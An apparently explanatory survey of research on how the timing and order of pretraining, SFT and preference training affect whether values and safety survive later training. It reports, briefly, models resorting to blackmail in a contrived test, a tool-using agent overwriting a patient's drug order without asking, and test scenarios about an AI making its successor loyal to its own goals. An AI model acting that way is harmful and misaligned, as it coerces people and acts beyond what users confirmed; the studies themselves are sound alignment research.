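SFT can also pass on another model's values, since another model often writes the example answers. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the trained model kept two of Gemini's odd habits: doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With the answers originally used for Olmo, both habits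 largely disappeared.

For each habit, the team found a small group of prompts, about 5 to 10 percent of the total, where replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the habit. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect. So a stance that appears during SFT may have entered the teacher model through reinforcement learning, and a developer may not be able to remove it by filtering the training data.

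### The argument for training when young

If earlier stages matter this much, perhaps value training should begin even earlier, as a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years proposes in *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay on lessons from operant conditioning. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary perceptual discriminations more quickly and reliably than adults do. Dogs that learn basic obedience as puppies do better in later training, and what adult dogs learn in comparable classes breaks down more easily.

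The neuroscientist recommends starting preference training as soon as a model shows identifiably good or bad behavior, and repeating it periodically throughout training. A model might be easier to steer that early because its parameters hold less information. Its values might also last longer if it already had them when it learned everything else.

The argument's weak point is the explanation of the animal results. The neuroscientist suspects that young mammals learn well mainly because evolution has given them high neural plasticity while they depend on their parents. This plasticity later declines, which protects what the parents taught. A network has no such developmental program, so something else would have to play the same role for the argument to hold.

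The learning rate is one candidate. Under the usual cosine schedule, the first tenth of training gets about 20 percent of the total learning rate and the last tenth almost none. But developers can raise the rate again at any time, and many do so in midtraining, a stage on higher-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Raising the rate exposes what the model learned early to change. An adult rat can't regain a pup's plasticity this way, and its reduced plasticity protects what it learned early.

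The essay's alternative explanation is that untrained circuits are easier to train because they contain less. This applies more naturally to networks, but knowing little could either help or hinder a model in learning a value. The model may have room for the value but lack the concepts it requires. For example, a model can't learn to be honest about its mistakes before it can recognize them.

Reinforcement learning can work before pretraining is finished. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found that it substantially improved reasoning in a model that had completed only a quarter of its pretraining. In a later version, Bansal and colleagues report that early reinforcement learning alone often matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. However, they measured reasoning and did not test whether values learned early last.

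### Early exposure with a fixed amount of data

A fair test of early training has to hold the amount of data constant, since starting earlier usually means training for longer. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for capabilities in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then post-trained it on a specialized dataset, such as texts about music. Finally, they fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry, to see how much of what it had learned about music it would retain.

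In one experiment, researchers mixed between none and all of the music data into pretraining, then post-trained every model on the full music dataset until it stopped improving. All the models ended this stage with nearly the same loss on music. But after further training on chemistry, the models that had also seen music during pretraining had forgotten less about music. A test right after post-training would not have shown this difference.

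Those models had also trained on more music in total. To rule out quantity as an explanation, the next experiment trained every model on each music text exactly once, during either pretraining or post-training. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry stage. Dividing the texts between the two stages gave the best final result.

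The experiment doesn't show that the beginning of training is special. The researchers mixed the music into ordinary web text instead of putting it first, so they compared spreading the data out with saving it all for a separate stage. To test whether early data has a special effect, they would have had to compare music in the first tenth of pretraining with the same music in the last tenth.

Their theory suggests why mixing might help. Suppose a feature's strength is the product $ab$ of two weights in successive layers, and the task requires a strength of 1. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

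$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

If both weights start at 0, neither ever changes. If both start at 0.1, they take about 3.0 units of time to reach 0.9, compared with 7.6 if they start at 0.001. A network that began to develop music features during pretraining can strengthen them in post-training, while a network without them has to adapt its general features. Later training on chemistry changes those general features again, but it doesn't change the first network's music features, because chemistry texts don't activate them.

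Under this theory, early exposure matters because it gives the model separate features to build on. The theory does not require a special period of flexibility. Real weights are rarely exactly zero, so starting late should slow the development of new features rather than prevent it.

The theory also implies that some values, such as honesty, will be harder to protect than knowledge of music. Honesty is relevant to almost every conversation, so most later training will activate the features it depends on. Feng and colleagues found similar benefits for instruction following and for a model with 1 billion parameters, but they measured loss on text rather than values, and their later stages didn't include preference training.

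### Value documents in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put material about values into pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, the last 50 billion in midtraining. For some models, about 1 percent of the text consisted of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and acted well, while for others the AI acted badly.

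The researchers then gave the models two sets of multiple-choice scenarios, such as whether an AI should make its successor loyal to its own goals. The documents described situations like those in the first set. The second set came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
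|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the effect lasted through SFT and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

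Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, the final 10 percent of training before SFT, and this produced most of the benefit. So a model doesn't seem to need such documents from the beginning, at least when the learning rate rises again before it sees them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is much less encouraging. The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one on about 340 million tokens of the same good documents and the other on as many tokens of the bad ones. Both then went through SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning, without any safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the good documents still led to better answers than the bad ones, though the difference was smaller. In realistic conversations, the two models generally behaved alike. In tests where the model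 acted as an agent, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without these documents.

Quantity could explain some of this, since Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, 16 times as many as the other study. But the model, the later training and the tests also differed. In both studies, the effect was strongest on questions close to the documents, so the documents may teach a model what a good AI would choose in a quiz without making it act that way. OpenAI left open whether putting the documents into pretraining would work better.

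Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they introduced safety material. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety material consisted of harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refused harmful requests. Some models saw this material from the start and others only after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. Another group trained only on safe text and never saw it.

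The models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest with ordinary text generation, both before and after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at the beginning (0 percent) or at 20 percent worked best. Starting at the beginning was also best with a search method that avoids continuations the model associates with a marker for harmful content.

Models that started on safety material earlier also got more of it, and a model that started at 60 percent had it for less than half of pretraining. If only an early start or the amount of material mattered, starting at 0 percent should always have given the best results. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the models that started later had trained only on safe text until then, which may itself have helped.

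### Values lost to helpfulness training

How long an early value lasts also depends on what the model learns next. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents expressing compassion for animals. They then trained copies of it on general helpfulness data or on code, using SFT (5,000 examples) or reinforcement learning (1,500 examples).

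A judge model scored the answers to 30 English questions from ANIMA, a benchmark of moral reasoning about animals. One question came from a farmer thinking of culling wild horses. The model with helpfulness SFT discussed permits and the cost per animal. The model with coding SFT also presented culling as the most effective option, but mentioned the ethical problems and suggested fertility control or relocation.

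| Training after the compassion documents | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| SFT on code | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 30.3% |

The difference between helpfulness and coding SFT was almost as large on 84 questions in other languages, even though all the SFT data was in English. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness SFT uses many of the same internal features as compassion does, while coding SFT uses mostly different ones. This agrees with the theory of separate features, but they didn't look inside the models to check.

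Reinforcement learning on code cut the score in half, so training on code wasn't always harmless. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models. The drop after helpfulness SFT may partly reflect a general loss of quality. Dolly, the helpfulness dataset, has known errors, and about a tenth of the sampled answers from the model trained on it were garbled. That model's score on ANIMA's control questions fell from 56 to 22 percent, while coding SFT raised the score to 78 percent.

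The researchers also report that helpfulness SFT damaged moral reasoning in general. It scored 25.5 points lower than coding SFT on 67 English questions from another benchmark, MORU. A separate evaluation on the same questions found a difference of only 2.8 points, so this result is much less certain.

The most important missing control is a Llama model that was not trained on the compassion documents. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the original 60.2 percent came from those documents or whether any of their effect remained after helpfulness training. A model trained on a third subject, such as mathematics, would also show whether code weakens that effect unusually little or helpfulness data weakens it unusually much.

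*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), by two of the same researchers, introduces the method and argues that documents teach values more robustly than instruction examples do, but acknowledges that limited computing power ruled out a clean comparison. A document can describe a value in many settings, which may help the model generalize that value, but OpenAI's results show that such generalization isn't guaranteed.

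### Timing, repetition and quantity

Early learning alone is the least supported explanation for why some values last. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents added in the final tenth of training before SFT gave most of the benefit, and Sam and colleagues often got the safest models by starting their interventions later.

The amount of data probably affects whether a model learns a value, but it doesn't fully explain why the value persists. Feng and colleagues improved retention without adding any data, and Sam and colleagues' models trained on the most safety material weren't always the safest.

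Repeated exposure has the best support, if "repeated" means training on the same kind of material at several points, mixed with other text. In the fixed-budget experiment, no text appeared twice, but both pretraining and post-training covered the subject. The neuroscientist's advice to train periodically therefore looks sounder than the advice to begin as early as possible. However, the evidence mainly concerns capabilities in small models, and the advice may not hold for values that later training works against.

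A direct test would train three models on the same set of value documents, placed in the first tenth of pretraining for one model, in the last tenth for another, and evenly throughout for the third. The learning rate would stay constant so that no position got larger update steps. A fourth model would see twice as many value documents, spread evenly. All four would then go through the same SFT and preference training, followed by fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Researchers would compare how the models acted in unfamiliar situations after each stage.

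If documents have more effect early in training, the model trained on them first should retain the value best. If repetition matters, the model trained on evenly spread documents should retain it better than either of the models trained on them all at once. If only quantity matters, the three positions should give similar results, and the model trained on twice as many documents should retain the value better than the other three.

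## Training on safety first or on helpfulness first

Developers often train a model on two objectives one after the other, such as avoiding harm and being helpful, and must choose the order. If both stages reached their ideal solution, the order would not matter. In practice, the second stage can erase part of what the model learned in the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several studies have trained models in both orders to see which objective suffers more from coming first, and their results differ widely.

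### Safety tasks followed by capability tasks

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning to train the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on a safety task and a capability task, in both orders. They paired each of three safety tasks with each of three capability tasks. The safety tasks were judging whether a statement about a social group is toxic (ToxiGen), answering questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ), and replying gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). The capability tasks were questions about science and common sense. Each task had 2,261 training examples, and they ran each experiment with three random seeds.

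In all nine combinations, the safety task lost more from coming first than the capability task did. The average loss was 17.9 percentage points for safety and 3.8 for capability. The difference was especially large for BBQ and the science questions. Training on BBQ last instead of first raised the model's BBQ score from 54.6 to 97.7 percent and lowered its science score from 77.6 to 76.2 percent.

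The losses were also uneven across social groups. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the difference between the loss for one group $g$ and the overall loss:

$$\text{biased forgetting}_g = \text{forgetting}_g - \text{forgetting}_{\text{overall}}$$

After the model was trained on yes-or-no questions about common sense, its accuracy on ToxiGen fell by 38 points overall and by about 48 points for statements about Muslims. The extra drop of about 10 points is the biased forgetting for this group, and an average score would not show it.

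These results are weaker evidence about values than about test performance. After the yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy on ToxiGen was 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It may have lost the link between the question and the required form of answer. On SaFeRDialogues, where the model wrote its own replies, its score fell by only 0.8 to 4.4 points.

To explain why some tasks are easier to forget, Ung and colleagues looked at the shape of the loss after the first stage. If that stage ends near a minimum, the gradient of its loss is close to zero. Further movement then raises the loss by about

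$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is how far the parameters move in the second stage and $H$ is the curvature of the first task's loss. As in the theory of Springer and colleagues, the damage grows with the square of the movement, and it is greater where the loss curves sharply. BBQ and ToxiGen ended in markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks did, and SaFeRDialogues did not. Across the six tasks, sharpness accounted for 85 percent of the variation in average forgetting, although six is a small number. Raising the learning rate of the second stage also increased forgetting, as the formula would suggest.

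### Agents that act before asking

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that agents, models that carry out a task in several steps with tools, kept most of their safety gain after helpfulness training. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to erase safety in agents too. The experiments used the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools.

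Most of these requests are legitimate but leave something out. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 milligrams and overwrote the existing order. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

An evaluator model scored each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 model versions and turned them into preference pairs. The chosen attempt had to score at least 2 points higher than the rejected one on safety (S), helpfulness (H) or the average of the two (S&H).

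Plaut then trained four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) with DPO on S alone, H alone, S then H, H then S, and S&H. In the two-stage runs, the model from the first stage became the reference model for the second. Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, with three random seeds. If GPT-5 mini had rated the training data, Qwen 3 32B scored the trained model, and vice versa, so a model couldn't get a high score just by learning one evaluator's quirks.

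The table averages Plaut's scores over the four models and both evaluators, with β at 0.05.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

To measure how much of the safety gain survived the helpfulness stage, Plaut defined persistence:

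$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $(S,H)$ means safety training followed by helpfulness training. A persistence of 1 means that the helpfulness stage did not reduce safety, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than one trained only on helpfulness. Llama's safety scores were 2.46 after safety training, 2.39 after both stages and 1.495 after helpfulness training alone, so its persistence was (2.39 − 1.495)/(2.46 − 1.495), or 0.93.

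On average, 84 percent of the safety gain persisted after helpfulness training, whether β was 0.05 or 0.1. Individual models ranged from 64 to 105 percent. When helpfulness training came first, an average of only 11 percent of the helpfulness gain persisted after safety training with β at 0.05, and 4 percent with β at 0.1. Neither average was clearly different from zero.

### A difference between objectives, not orders

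The two orders produced nearly the same models, even though these percentages seem to show a large effect of order. With β at 0.05, the models trained on safety first were slightly safer and slightly more helpful. With β at 0.1, they were slightly less safe (2.05 against 2.12) and somewhat more helpful (1.83 against 1.70). Safety training had a larger effect than helpfulness training whether it came first or last.

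Persistence can differ greatly between two objectives even when order has no effect. Suppose all the models lie on a straight line between "helpfulness only" and "safety only", and both orders end at the same point, 84 percent of the way toward safety. Safety persistence would be 0.84 and helpfulness persistence 0.16. The two values would add up to 1 wherever on the line that point was. Plaut's add up to 0.95 and 0.88, close to what one would expect if order made no difference.

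Across all of Plaut's training runs, safer models tended to be less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77 percent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Neither order avoided this trade-off, and neither did training on both objectives at once. Yet the tasks allow a model to do well on both. GPT-5.1, one of the models whose attempts went into the training data, averaged 2.35 on safety and 2.54 on helpfulness.

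Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, and so too weak to erase much of the safety training. The scores give some reason to suspect this, because helpfulness training alone did not make the original models more helpful. After safety training, the helpfulness stage recovered a little under a fifth of the lost helpfulness and reversed about a sixth of the safety gain. Plaut argues that the reference model can't explain the small effect of the helpfulness stage, since the safety stage had the same kind of constraint and changed the models much more.

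Part of the reason may be how Plaut built the pairs. Scores were whole numbers up to 3, and the two attempts in a pair had to differ by at least 2 points, so an attempt that scored 2 on helpfulness could never be the rejected one. An attempt that points out missing information and offers clear options typically scores 2 on helpfulness and 3 on safety, which means the helpfulness data never directly trained the models against this cautious behavior. The original models' main habit was to act at once and unsafely. That typically scores 0 or 1 on safety, so the safety data could directly train the models against it.

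Plaut suggests a similar explanation, that safety training may produce a model already close to a local optimum for helpfulness. Adding pairs in which an attempt scoring 3 on helpfulness is preferred to one scoring 2 would help test this. Plaut could also extend the second stage until the model was as helpful as one trained only on helpfulness, then measure how much safety remained.

### Both orders in chat models

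In one chat comparison, the objective trained last had a clearer advantage. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model on harmlessness pairs from SafeRLHF and helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, in both orders. They measured harmlessness as the share of AdvBench requests the model answered safely, and helpfulness as its win rate on ordinary chat prompts.

The published results for ordinary DPO appear to contain a copying error. The paper's comparison of the two orders lists the same scores for both, 75.07 and 62.36 percent, but different averages. The scores match the average listed for helpfulness first. For harmlessness first, the main two-objective results give 66.53 and 72.29 percent. Their average is 69.41, which differs by one digit from the 64.41 printed in the comparison. The table uses 66.53 and 72.29 percent for the harmlessness-first row.

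| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 66.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |

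With ordinary DPO, each objective scored 9 or 10 points higher when it was trained last. By Plaut's formula, 54 percent of the harmlessness gain remained after helpfulness training, and 64 percent of the helpfulness gain remained after harmlessness training. Safety was therefore no more durable than helpfulness here, unlike in Plaut's agents.

Lin and colleagues' method, OrthAlign, tries to protect the first objective. It breaks the parameter changes from the first stage into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly that stage used them. The second stage may then change the model only along directions that the first stage barely used. A search sets the number of these directions, allowing more as long as the estimated reward on the earlier data doesn't fall too far.

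OrthAlign raised the persistence of harmlessness from 54 to 96 percent when harmlessness was trained first, but when helpfulness was trained first, its persistence was 63 percent, no better than with ordinary DPO. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to order because the average of the two scores was similar in both orders, at 79.6 and 77.3 percent. But helpfulness differed by 9 points between the orders, so a developer who uses the method still has to choose the order with care.

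*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies a related projection to the opposite problem, in which safety training erases general skills.

### The effect of the data

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found that how much a model forgets depends on which two objectives it learns. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on several pairs of objectives, in both orders. They replaced the reference model between stages, but always tested the result against the original model. Their accuracy measure is the share of held-out pairs for which training strengthened the preference for the chosen answer, so 50 percent means no overall change.

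In the first stage of training on HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered accuracy on the helpfulness pairs to 38.1 percent, and helpfulness training lowered accuracy on the harmlessness pairs to 41.1 percent. After the second stage, the harmlessness-first model scored 61.4 percent on harmlessness and 57.8 percent on helpfulness, compared with 59.7 and 55.4 percent for the helpfulness-first model. The harmlessness-first model did slightly better on both, but differences of about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

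On PKU-SafeRLHF, when harmlessness training came first, accuracy on the harmlessness pairs did not fall after helpfulness training. It was 95.6 percent after the harmlessness stage and 95.9 percent after the helpfulness stage. The safety signal in this dataset is much stronger. The objectives also conflict less, since helpfulness training alone raised accuracy on the harmlessness pairs to 73.5 percent.

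Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether forgetting occurs because the two objectives push the parameters in opposite directions. They found that the objectives' gradients were nearly at right angles during the second stage in every setting. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, attribute forgetting to interference between gradients.

The curvature formula may explain how a model can forget without such a conflict. Near the end of the first stage, the gradient of the first objective is small, so avoiding its direction gives little protection. The damage comes from moving the parameters far, or along directions in which the first loss curves sharply. OrthAlign could still work if the directions that the first stage barely used also have little curvature. Bhandari and colleagues measured only the parameters added by LoRA, so their results don't settle the question.

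### Why the results differ

The table shows how results change when safety training comes last instead of first. "Other objective" means capability in the study by Ung and colleagues and helpfulness in the others.

| Study | Change in safety | Change in other objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ung and colleagues, average of nine combinations | +17.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Lin and colleagues, ordinary DPO | +8.5 points | −9.9 points |
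| Bhandari and colleagues, HH-RLHF | −1.7 points | −2.4 points |
| Plaut, β = 0.05 (scores from 0 to 3) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Plaut, β = 0.1 (scores from 0 to 3) | +0.07 | −0.13 |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as safe behavior. In chat, safety usually means refusing harmful requests, and a model trained to comply more readily may refuse fewer of them. In ToolEmu, refusing is often unnecessary and sometimes dangerous, as when a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building. Asking a question or checking a record before acting can be both safe and helpful, so helpfulness training is less likely to remove this kind of caution.

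The training method also matters. Ung and colleagues used SFT in both stages, and SFT can change a model's stances more than training on standard preference data does. Their capability tasks also required short answers in a fixed format, and training on them could easily overwrite the format learned from a safety task.

The second stage may also have moved the model by very different amounts in the two studies. Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and three passes over the data, while Plaut used half that rate and one pass per stage in the two-stage runs. This could help explain why safety persisted better in Plaut's experiments, but batch size, β and the data also affect how far the model moves. A better comparison would measure how far each second stage moved the model and how well it taught the new objective. If safety still persisted better in agents than in chat models when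 both had moved equally far, the type of behavior would be the more likely cause.

### Training on both objectives together

Mixing the objectives should limit forgetting, because the safety pairs keep correcting the model whenever helpfulness training makes it rank them wrongly. In sequential training, this correction stops after the safety stage. *Selective Generalization* includes mixed training among seven methods for keeping a model aligned while it learns a new task, along with a version that gives the alignment data extra weight.

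The experiments don't yet show that mixing is better for safety and helpfulness. Plaut's combined training ended with results close to those of both sequences, but it had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the evaluator, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each separate objective. Three passes over the data made up for only part of this shortage. The combined training also used pairs selected by the average of the two scores, rather than shuffling the safety and helpfulness pairs together.

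Lin and colleagues tested MODPO, a variant of DPO that trains on both objectives at once. Ordinary sequential DPO had a higher average score in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, with Mistral and the HelpSteer2 dataset, MODPO averaged 68.3 percent and sequential DPO 57.1 percent. But MODPO changes the loss as well as the schedule, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of mixing either. The missing experiment would train one model on the safety and helpfulness pairs in random order and two others on the same pairs in sequence, with the same number of steps and no change of reference model.

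### When a second pass over safety data helps

A developer who receives a model with weakened safety can't change the order of its earlier training, but can add another safety stage. Ung and colleagues added one after the capability stage. Training on a random 5 percent of the original safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the model's accuracy on the safety task and only slightly reduced its accuracy on the capability task. Five training steps with access to all the safety data had a similar effect.

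Such a repair works well only if safety training leaves the other objective mostly intact. Results from the reverse order are a good indication of whether it does, because that order also ends with safety training. In six of the nine combinations, safety training reduced accuracy on the capability task by about 1 point or less. In Plaut's experiments, however, it removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain. Another safety stage there would probably trade helpfulness for safety again, so a developer would do better to add examples of attempts that score well on both objectives.

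The model may have recovered quickly because it had kept some of its earlier safety training, as in the relearning experiments of Huang and colleagues, or because 113 examples are enough to teach these tasks to any model that already knows the answer format. Researchers could test this by giving the same examples to a model trained only on the capability task. If that model did just as well, it would have learned the safety task from scratch in the extra stage. Testing both models on new kinds of safety question would show whether the repair extends beyond the original task.
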